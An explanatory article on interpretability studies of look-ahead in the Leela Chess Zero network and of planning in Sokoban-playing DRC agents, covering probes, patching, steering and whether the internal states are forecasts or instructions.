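# Look-ahead and plans inside chess and Sokoban networks: are they predictions, instructions or both?

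## What are these game agents, and what is asked about their internal states?

A neural network that plays a board game takes in the current position and outputs a move. In between, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Nobody knows what most of them represent, or whether they represent anything. But in a few of these networks, researchers have found activations that correspond to moves the network has not yet made. The best studied are Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, and the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

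The natural word for these activations is "plan", which can mean a forecast of what the plan's owner will do or an instruction to do it. Forecasts and instructions go wrong in different ways. Philosophers have studied this difference since the 1950s, mostly in people and animals. The two game networks make good test cases because the rules of both games are exact and the networks' internals can be inspected.

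### The two games

The relevant feature of chess here is the forced line, in which a player makes a move that leaves the opponent only one reasonable reply and has a strong move ready for the position after that reply. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses one such puzzle as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only response is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. On its own, the first move would just lose a knight, but the rook move that follows makes it the only winning move on the board.

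A "move" here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply. So the knight's jump is the 1st move, the pawn's capture is the 2nd, and the rook's checkmate is the 3rd. The best sequence of moves for both sides from a given position is called its principal variation.

Sokoban is a one-player game in which an agent moves around a grid with walls, boxes and target squares, and has to get every box onto a target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with an 8 by 8 grid, four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it walks into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved,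 although the episode may continue for another hundred steps. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and −0.01 for each step. The same action on the same board always has the same result.

In both games, then, a player who judges a move only by how the board looks right after it will play badly. But a Sokoban player makes every move, while in chess the opponent makes the 2nd move of a line, between Leela's 1st and 3rd.

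### The two networks

People normally run Leela as a chess engine with two parts, a neural network and a search program outside it. The search program (Monte Carlo tree search) explores many possible continuations from the current position and runs the network on the positions it reaches. One output part of the network, the policy head, gives a probability for every legal move, and another, the value head, estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the search gives more visits to moves with a higher policy probability or a better predicted outcome, and that the engine plays the move with the most visits.

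Jenner and colleagues studied the policy alone, without the search program that tries out moves. The network receives one board, runs once through its 15 layers, and outputs its move probabilities. It still plays chess well. A Lichess bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

A network could manage that by learning a huge number of rules of thumb about what good moves look like. Or it might perform look-ahead, which means using information about later moves in a line of play to choose its present move. Look-ahead in this sense is weaker than search, which requires generating several candidate lines or plans, comparing them and selecting one. A network could look two moves ahead along one line without comparing that line with any other.

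Leela's layout makes it convenient to study. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a string of word fragments ("tokens"). Each square has its own vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. At the end, the network scores a move using only the vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. It therefore makes sense to ask what the network stores at a particular square after a particular layer, such as h4 after layer 10. BT4, the newer Leela network that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines, also takes the 64 squares as its input sequence.

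The original Leela network took the last eight board positions as input, and Jenner and colleagues retrained theirs slightly so that it needs only the current one. The network keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so whatever it computes about the rook on h4 while choosing the knight move is lost when the pass ends. When it later chooses the rook move, it starts again from the new board.

The other fact is that the network's developers trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. They adjusted the policy head to match the share of visits the search had given each move, and the value head to match the result of the game. The policy network thus learned to reproduce the results of a search that had examined later positions, but its training data did not include the search itself.

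Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to see how well a fairly generic network could play games that seem to require planning. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. They did not build in a component that predicts the next board from an action, or a planning program that uses such predictions.

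Like Leela, the DRC preserves the geometry of the board. Its hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the Sokoban level. Each layer has 32 channels. The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action, for nine updates in sequence. Each update at a square draws mainly on the squares next to it, but an additional pathway spreads summary information across the whole board.

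Unlike Leela, the DRC starts each step from the hidden state it had at the end of the previous one, so an activation that corresponds to a push ten steps away can in principle stay in the network until the push happens. This is the most important difference between the two systems for anyone who wants to know whether an internal state gets carried out.

The DRC also has a policy head and a value head. The value head estimates future reward, and during training the reward the agent obtains is compared with this estimate. After training, Bush and colleagues' agent took the action its policy head scored highest, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a separately trained DRC(3,3) that sees 10-by-10 levels as coloured pixels. Because the two studies examine different networks with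 the same architecture, their numbers are not interchangeable.

Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behaviour. Their agent coped with new levels, learned from little data, and did better when given extra time to think. But a mechanism other than a plan could produce such behaviour, so researchers had to look inside the agent to settle the matter.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers look inside in two ways. They read the activations, or they change them and watch what happens.

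The tool for reading is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and learns to predict some chosen fact. Bush and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know whether the activations at a square carry information about which way the agent will next push a box off that square. There are five possible answers: up, down, left, right, or never. Their simplest probe takes the 32 numbers *g* that one layer holds at the square and computes a score for each answer *k*,

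*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from examples. The highest score is the probe's prediction. The whole probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. If it does well on levels it has never seen, the information was there to read.

The best 3rd move in a chess puzzle follows from the position on the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from the raw board without using Leela. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports the standard worry that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use. Experimenters guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training the same probe on something else for comparison. Bush and colleagues used the raw Sokoban board, and Jenner and colleagues used a copy of Leela with random weights. If the probe succeeds on the trained network and does badly on the comparison,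 the network rather than the probe has computed the information.

Even a good probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information it finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the accepted view that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe could find a clear representation of a Sokoban network's future pushes even if no later computation used it.

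To show use, one has to intervene. The experiments on the two networks rely on three kinds of intervention.

Activation patching uses two boards with a small difference, such as a single pawn, that changes the best move. The experimenter runs the network on both boards, then runs it on the original again while replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the original board's winning move falls sharply, the replaced activations contained information the network used to favor that move. Experimenters usually measure the drop in the move's log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%.

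Ablation is a cruder method that removes part of a network's computation, typically by setting it to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. The part can be as small as one number that governs how much information flows from one square to another, or as large as dozens of channels. However, the network may perform badly just because the zeros create a state that never arose in training. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced that risk by zeroing only what a channel had carried over from the previous step. The network then recomputed the channel from the latest board, so the channel lost its memory but kept roughly normal values. A second safeguard is to ablate a comparable part elsewhere and check whether performance drops as much.

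Steering goes further, since it puts something in. Bush and colleagues took the weights *w*ₖ that their probe had learned for an answer such as "right" and added them to the activations at a chosen square:

*g* ← *g* + *w*ₖ.

If the network uses those activations the way the probe reads them, it should now act as though that square were marked "right". As a control, the researchers also added vectors of similar size from untrained probes, which should have no systematic effect. A successful ablation, which disables part of the network, shows that the part mattered for something. Successful steering is more informative because it shows that a particular change in content leads to a particular change in behavior.

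With these tools, the researchers concluded that both networks encode later moves and use them to choose the present one, but they describe what is encoded differently. Jenner and colleagues describe future optimal moves. Bush and colleagues describe predictions of how the agent will act and plans that guide it. Taufeeque and colleagues say the activations represent a propensity to move in a given direction. These descriptions are not quite equivalent, because a claim about the best move can be true even if the agent never plays it, a prediction that the agent will play it cannot, and a propensity is neither true nor false.

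### The shopping list

In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration of the difference between a description and an instruction, which Millikan retells in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). A grocery list can be used as instructions for what to buy or as a record of what has been bought. Suppose the list includes eggs but there are none in the bag. If the list is a record, it is wrong, and the remedy is to cross out "eggs". If it is a shopping list, the contents of the bag are wrong, and the remedy is to go back to the shop.

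Millikan calls a representation descriptive when it has to match the world and is at fault if it does not, and directive when the world has to come to match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A description's truth condition is what must be the case for it to be true, and a directive's satisfaction condition is what somebody or something must bring about to fulfil it. (Millikan uses "satisfaction condition" for both, but separate terms make them easier to distinguish.) In the grocery case both conditions are the same, that the eggs are in the bag. The two lists may even look identical. They differ in how people use them, including what people do when a list does not match what is in the bag.

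The same question arises for an activation in the DRC that marks a box as going right from a certain square. Suppose the agent pushes the box up instead. If the activation described what would happen, it was false, but if it was a directive, it went unfulfilled, and any mistake was in the push. Millikan proposes that some representations are both descriptions and directives. She suggests that human intentions are among them, since an intention directs what a person does and also lets the person plan around it.

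The experimental tools do not settle this by themselves. A probe recovers the items on the list but does not show whether the list is a description or a directive. Interventions give better evidence, but a change in behaviour alone is not enough, because descriptions affect behaviour too. If someone writes "eggs" on a cook's inventory, the cook may start an omelette. A directive reading would need more specific evidence that putting "eggs" on the list tends to result in eggs in the bag. Steering can test for that, but a positive result may not rule out the descriptive reading, because some descriptions also help to bring about what they describe, as when a bank fails because everyone believes it will.

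### States about positions that do not exist yet

Most theories of how an internal state comes to be about something start from easier cases than look-ahead. For example, when Leela processes a board with a white knight on it, the knight causes the activations that represent it. If those activations represented the knight on the wrong square, anyone could find the error by comparing them with the board.

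The rook on h4 is different because no position with that rook on h4 exists when the network computes its first move, and a position that does not exist yet cannot cause anything. Any match between the network's present state and the later position must have another explanation. The network may predict the later position from the present board, as an astronomer calculates an eclipse. Or its state may help produce the moves that lead to that position. Unlike the astronomer's calculation, which has no effect on the moon, a network's representation of its own next moves may well influence those moves.

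The two studies labelled the data for their probes in different ways. Bush and colleagues could not tell from a Sokoban board alone which way a box would go, so they let the agent play the level to the end and then labelled each earlier board by what the agent had gone on to do. Their formal definition makes the correct label depend on the board, the square, the boards seen so far and the agent's own parameters, so the label for the same square of the same board may differ between agents. In the chess study, the labels came from a database of puzzles with known solutions, and the best third move doesn't depend on who is playing. But Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves with at least 50% probability on each of its own moves in the line. On those puzzles, the best move is also the move Leela would play, so a probe's accuracy cannot show which of the two the network represents.

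The position in which a represented move would be played may also never arise. The rook can give mate on h4 only if Leela first plays the knight to g6. If the network represents the rook move and then chooses a different first move, there is no later board to check the representation against. It is then unclear whether the representation was false, unfulfilled, or perhaps still correct about what would have happened. In chess, the opponent can have the same effect by not playing the expected reply. Sokoban has no opponent and no luck, so whether the represented push takes place depends entirely on the agent. Suppose an experimenter adds "right" to the activations at a square and the agent then pushes the box right. The activation now matches what happened, but it would be odd to call this a good forecast by the agent, since the experimenter put it there and the agent made it come true.

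## Does Leela Chess Zero encode moves it has not yet played?

Leela might choose its moves without representing later ones, in which case it would have no state about a future move that could be a false prediction or an unfulfilled instruction. To play the knight to g6, it may need only a rule of thumb that such a sacrifice is usually strong when the king is cornered and a rook is nearby. Jenner and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish look-ahead from rules of this kind, and the later studies of Leela's look-ahead build on their methods.

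### Puzzles that a small network gets wrong

Strong human players do not calculate in every position, and there is no reason to expect a network to. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted positions that a player would probably get wrong without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, whose software extracts them from games between people. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. The database also supplies the principal variation, which is at least three moves long in these puzzles.

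Jenner and colleagues then filtered the puzzles using Little Demon 2, a much weaker version of Leela with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the line. They also discarded it if Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, because when the opponent has several sensible replies, there is no single 3rd move to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles that Leela solves, which left about 22,500. They chose their cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. Sandmann and colleagues, who later applied the same filter, give stricter thresholds of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.

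The weak network, which has 390,000 parameters, is a stand-in for simple pattern recognition. If it finds a move, the move probably looks good at a glance. If only the large network finds the move, that network may be looking ahead, or it may have learned more patterns.

Little Demon 2 also helped choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred variants, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed, or one non-pawn piece moved to an empty square. They kept variants that brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They then dropped variants that made the position much better for the player, because these often just added a stronger move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they chose the variant that changed Little Demon 2's output least.

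In the running example, the h-pawn takes the knight, which opens the h-file for the rook to move from d4 to h4 and give mate. On the altered board, something on h6 blocks the file. The knight can still jump and the pawn can still take it, but the sacrifice no longer leads to mate. Leela's choice of move changes a great deal between the two boards, while Little Demon 2's hardly changes. So the differences in Leela's activations that change its move probably relate to the mate.

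### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers of the example, the patch matters most at h6, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers it matters most at g6, one of the two squares the network uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important. That square is still empty and the knight move does not touch it, but the rook lands there on the 3rd move.

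Across the whole dataset, patching the landing square of the 3rd move at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the 1st move, averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison, since the largest of about 60 effects will usually be well above the typical one.

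Sandmann and colleagues studied the same puzzle with a version of the "logit lens", which reads a move distribution out of a middle layer by switching off what the later layers would add and passing the result to the policy head. After layer 4, this readout puts 69% on a quiet rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen. The knight sacrifice stays below 10% through layer 7, becomes the top move at layer 9 with 15%, rises to 35% at layer 11 and 53% at layer 12, then dips before ending at 71%. The steep part of the rise comes at about the depth where the rook's landing square matters in the patching experiments. This is only one puzzle, and a readout that skips half the network does not show what the network would have played. But the order is what one would expect if the network responded to an obvious threat early and the sacrifice gained support only after more computation.

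A patch at h4 shows that something stored there affects the knight move, but not what is stored or how it gets to g6.

### How the information reaches the first move

Each attention head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs), which determines how much information moves from the sending square to the receiving square. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, so it has 360 heads and about 1.5 million of these attention weights.

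When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, the 12th head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one linking the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's. In the example, this link would carry information from h4 to g6. The researchers call this direction "backward in time" because information about a later move goes to the square of an earlier one.

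They then set this one weight, out of 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a far smaller effect. In the great majority of puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so either the information can usually travel by other routes or the move often does not depend on it.

Sandmann and colleagues tried to measure how often the right move needs look-ahead. They used puzzles in which a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not, and read the policy out just before the last layer. Where patching indicated look-ahead, cutting the L12H12 link removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Also cutting the matching link in another head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, so L13H3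 acts as a partial backup. Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may travel by still other paths.

A different group of heads seems to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. Their attention weights follow the moves of one kind of piece. A "rook head", for instance, mostly links squares that a rook could travel between. By looking through examples, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They suspected the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached.

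To test this in a puzzle whose 3rd move is a rook move, they zeroed every weight that carries information out of the landing square in the rook heads. They kept the link back to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still register the move but not its consequences. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move dropped by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did cutting the links leading out of a random square. The researchers restricted this test to lines longer than three moves, where the 3rd move has further consequences to work out. This excluded the example with the mate on h4, because the mate ends its line.

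### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

These interventions suggest that Leela uses something about h4, but the researchers also wanted to know whether the activations identify h4 as the landing square of the 3rd move. They trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its weights. The probe takes the landing square of the 1st move, *t*₁, as given, since Leela's own output supplies it. It then scores every square *y* as a candidate for the landing square of the 3rd move:

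*s*(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*₁)) + *c*.

Here *h*(*y*) is Leela's vector at square *y* after a given layer. The matrices *U* and *V*, which the probe learns, each compress such a vector from 768 numbers to 32. The dot stands for multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and *c* is a learned constant. The scores then become probabilities:

P(*y*) = exp *s*(*y*) / Σ exp *s*(*z*),

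where the sum runs over all 64 squares *z*. Such a probe is "bilinear" because, apart from the constant, its score is linear in each of the two vectors. In the example it succeeds if the vector at h4 matches the vector at g6 better than any other square's vector does. A second probe of the same form then works back from the landing square to the square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it predicted the right landing square 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same probe was right 15% of the time.

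The comparison matters more here than for Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe because this probe has about 49,000 weights, while theirs has 160. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can evidently extract something about the 3rd move from a scrambled copy of the board. But the gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training. The 92% also depends on the choice of puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, or Leela often chose another line, there would be no single right answer for a probe to find.

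### Sacrifices and other patterns

All these numbers come from puzzles that Leela solves. In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that their methods have to look for one particular line. When Leela fails to solve a puzzle, it may represent a wrong continuation, but there are many of these and no way to know which to look for. The results therefore do not show how often Leela looks ahead along a bad line or in ordinary positions.

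The effect appears even when Leela's final answer is wrong. On puzzles where a middle layer finds the right move but the final output does not choose it, Sandmann and colleagues could still read the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy. They also repeated the original tests on 23,601 solved puzzles, using Leela with its full game history instead of the retrained copy, and their probe reached 90% accuracy. The retraining is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. The check is only partly independent, because they built on the earlier code and studied the same Leela model.

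The filter's more important side effect is that the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 83% of the 22,500 puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. When they do, the player has usually sacrificed a piece and the opponent has taken it, as in the knight example. Little Demon 2 presumably has trouble with sacrifices, so a filter based on its failures favors puzzles that contain them.

When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17% separately, nearly all the effects were in the same direction but weaker. The exception was L12H12, where zeroing the link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's did less than zeroing all the head's other links. The researchers also checked whether the head was instead sending information to the square of the opponent's reply, which is the same as the 1st move's square when the opponent accepts a sacrifice. When the two squares differed, zeroing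 the link to the reply's square had even less effect. So L12H12's special role holds for sacrifices that the opponent accepts, but may not hold for much else.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by where their moves land. Each puzzle's label lists the landing squares of its first three moves in order, with each square numbered when it first appears. The knight example is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the rook lands somewhere new. In a 123 puzzle all three squares differ, and in a 122 puzzle the player's move, the 3rd in the sequence, lands where the opponent has just moved, typically to recapture. Patching the landing square of the 3rd move has a strong effect in 112 puzzles, a moderate one in 123 puzzles and a weak one in 122 puzzles. The attention head L12H12 stands out in 112 puzzles, while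 no single head matters much in the other two groups.

Cruz found that in longer lines, the landing square of the 5th move, the player's third turn, also affects the choice of the 1st move in most groups. The effect is clearest in 11223 puzzles, where the player sacrifices twice and then moves to a new square. It is barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the 5th move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The order that holds for moves 1, 2 and 3 also holds for moves 3, 4 and 5, though a few groups, such as 12334, do not fit this pattern. L12H12 is also involved and can carry information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's.

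Cruz reports that the network looks ahead as far as the 7th move, but the evidence for the 7th move is weak. The patching effect is small, and in the group that Cruz examined most closely, the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. The evidence for the 5th move is considerably stronger, though it also depends on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 matters more when a line leads to checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more when it does not.

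### The opponent's moves

The evidence so far concerns the player's own moves, and the results differ for the opponent's. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz trained probes that identified the opponent's landing squares with high accuracy, generally highest around layer 13. But patching the separate landing square of the 2nd or 4th move had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any group. The opponent's landing squares can be decoded from Leela, but nobody has shown that Leela uses this information.

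Some of the higher accuracy for the first two landing squares may come from the board itself, since the probes for those squares also did notably better than the later ones on a random network. The 4th move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the 5th, which may mean that Leela represents the opponent's later moves less directly than its own.

Jenner and colleagues had already noticed that the second move's square seemed unimportant and offered two possible reasons. One is that the opponent's replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. The other is that removing the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse, since a player does no worse when the opponent misses the best defence.

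The second explanation does not fit the knight example very well. Black's capture opens the file, and without it the rook has no mate, so Leela must represent the effect of the capture somewhere if it has worked out the mate. Patching may miss this because it detects only information that differs between the two boards. On the altered board, the pawn can still take the knight, so the activations that correspond to the capture may be nearly the same in both runs. Swapping them would then change little, even if the network relied on them.

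A better test of whether Leela handles its own moves differently from its opponent's would use altered boards on which the opponent's best reply changes. Leela chooses its own moves but not its opponent's, so a difference would be a clue to whether the network's states are forecasts or instructions. The current evidence for a difference is a null result from a method that was likely to miss the effect.

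### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues looked for one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares lines. Cruz tested this using positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also needed its own clear reply and follow-up, the player's four moves across the two lines had to land on different squares, and the main line could not end in mate. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

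Patching the landing square of line B's 3rd move often raised the odds of line A's 1st move, and patching A's 3rd move likewise raised the odds of B's 1st. This is consistent with the follow-up to B supporting B's 1st move, and the network playing A when that support weakens. The attention head L12H12 mostly moved information within each line rather than between them.

Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. That seems fair for these positions, although the groups behind the published curves contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Calling this search is a stronger claim. The policy head turns all its scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. Leela may therefore compute support for each first move separately and compare the moves only in that final calculation. This would be look-ahead along two lines, with very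 little comparison between them.

Cruz also constructed a few positions by hand in which two different first moves lead to mate, because the Lichess database contained none of the kind he needed. In these positions, L12H12 linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st moves of both lines, although a follow-up that works after only one first move should not count in favour of the other. A few artificial positions cannot establish much, but they suggest that the head responds to promising pairs of squares and does not always keep the lines separate.

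### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

The main published objection is that all of this could be pattern recognition. *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, a LessWrong post, argues that Leela may have learned "multi-move patterns", which hold only if certain pieces will be able to reach certain squares later. The post contrasts these patterns with an algorithm, which would also work on unfamiliar positions. A network that relies on patterns needs to have seen many versions of each one.

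To test this, the post's author used composed chess problems, which rarely resemble positions from games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German problemists' association, the author kept 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. Leela found that move in slightly more than half of them. If it had done so by looking ahead to the mate, its value head should have given White a near-certain win. But the estimated chance of winning was around 40% for the mates it solved and around 30% for those it missed. Leela also solved longer mates more often than short ones, whereas a player who calculates finds longer mates harder. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even though White had a forced win and Leela had picked the right move.

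Jenner replied in the comments under the post that the composed problems were probably too hard, and that Leela may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without representing why it won. The filter with Little Demon 2 was meant to exclude such cases, but the composed problems had not gone through it. This answer is reasonable for the original puzzles, but it implies that Leela can pick the first move of a winning line without having found the line. The low estimates cannot be due to the value head having no access to look-ahead, since Jenner and colleagues report in the conference version that their results hold for the value network too.

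The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Its author accepts that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. Jenner finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expects most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

They are also partly addressing different claims. The post denies that Leela performs search or has learned a general algorithm, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim to have shown search. A pattern that holds only if the rook can reach h4 after the pawn has taken contains information about a later move. A network that uses this pattern to choose the knight move is therefore looking ahead, even if it does not search. To undercut that claim, one would need a simpler heuristic based only on the present board, such as whether h4 is empty, attacked by White's rook and on the same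 file as the black king.

The patching results and L12H12 do not rule out such a heuristic. Leela could be storing a fact about the present board at h4, and the head could be carrying that fact to g6. The probe makes this less likely because it picks out h4 from all the other squares White's pieces could reach, but a heuristic for squares that are dangerous to the king might also pick out h4.

The experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain this way. When the 3rd move is a rook move, the links out of its landing square matter in the rook heads but not in the heads for other pieces, although no rook stands there yet. The natural explanation is that the network works out what a rook would do from that square. Cutting the links out of a random square does less damage than it should if the effect came from a heuristic that uses the rook heads' information about open ranks and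 files.

Cruz's results give some support to both a general algorithm and pattern recognition. If the same head handles the 3rd and the 5th move whenever the squares follow the same pattern, Leela has learned something more general than a list of separate tricks. But this mechanism also depends on whether the squares coincide and whether mate is near, as one would expect of pattern recognition. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests trying chess with slightly different rules. Another test, proposed in the post, is to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach mate. An algorithm should carry over to helpmates better than a stock of patterns would. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search.

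Such experiments could show how general Leela's mechanism is. They matter less to the question of whether Leela has states that correspond to moves it has not yet played, because a multi-move pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 also requires such a state.

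## Do the Sokoban agents hold plans that steer what they do?

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, so any plans they hold developed because plans helped them earn reward. The first signs of planning came from how they played.

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with networks designed to imitate a planning procedure, for example by simulating future boards. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels, and the best of the specialised networks solved 84%. A large ResNet, a standard image-processing network with no memory, reached 96%, so a high score alone does not show planning. Two other results are harder to explain without planning. Although the agent had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making it stand still for up to ten "thinking steps" at the start also raised its success on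 medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the DRC's grid layout gained nothing.

The board does not change during a thinking step, so the agent gets no new information about the level. It must be using the time for computation that helps it later. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly.

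### What would count as a plan?

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans, which they define as sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Their evidence for the first and third conditions is quantitative. For the second, they mostly rely on watching plans change in individual levels, and researchers disagree about whether those changes amount to search.

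A second definition leaves evaluation out. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the kind of DRC(3,3) whose path channels Taufeeque and colleagues later described. They call any sequence of future actions a plan, and ask whether the network "causally represents" it. Let *z*ₜ be the network's internal state now, *s*ₖ a possible later board, and *a*ₖ the action the agent takes on that board. The network causally represents its plan if there is a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, that passes two tests:

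1. Prediction: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ), on average, for later steps *k* > *t*.
2. Causality: if someone changes *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions change so that *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) still holds.

Both tests compare the probe's reading with what the agent goes on to do. In the first, the experimenter leaves the network alone. In the second, the experimenter changes the network's internal state so that the probe gives a different reading, then checks whether the agent's actions change to match. A state that reflected the agent's coming actions without influencing them could pass the first test and fail the second.

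### Two arrows for every square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that an agent would store its plan square by square, and they looked for two concepts:

- *Agent Approach Direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again, and if so, which way it will be moving the next time it does.
- *Box Push Direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square, and if so, which way the next such box will go.

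Both concepts have the same five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box right from some square and, twenty steps later, push a different box up from the same square. The Box Push Direction of that square is "right" before the first push, "up" between the two pushes, and "never" after that.

The labels come from finished episodes, so each one records what the agent later did, good or bad. If the agent pushed a box into a corner and lost the level, the square's correct label is still the direction of that push. A probe can therefore score well whether it reads a reliable forecast or an instruction that the agent reliably carries out.

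### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 boards in all, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from levels the probes had not seen. Each layer had its own probe, which read the activations after the last of the three updates in a step. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because no box ever leaves most squares and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers used the F1 score instead:

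F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the class "right", *P* is the share of squares the probe marks "right" that have that label, and *R* is the share of squares with that label that the probe marks "right". A perfect probe scores 100%. The "macro F1" is the average of the five classes' scores, so "never" counts no more than any other class.

The simplest probe scored 91% to 93% on Box Push Direction for each of the four directions in layer 2, and 80% to 90% in the other two layers. It scored 72% to 84% on Agent Approach Direction. The same probe applied to the raw board scored zero for three of the four directions and at most 31% for the fourth.

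That is a weak baseline, since one square of the raw board shows only what stands there now. A fairer comparison gives both probes a patch of 3 by 3 squares. The probes on the raw board then score 33% to 42% for the directions, and those on the network's activations score 85% to 94%. Enlarging the patch helped the baseline far more than it helped the probes on the network. Most of what the network stores about a push from a square is therefore at that square, where an experimenter can change it.

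Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan in the form of a timetable of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes with 10,240 weights, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes did not do much better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to store which way a box will next leave a square, but not when. That fits the definition of Taufeeque and colleagues, in which the model *m* needs a later board as well as the network's present state. The arrows give a sequence of actions only when combined with the positions of the agent and the boxes.

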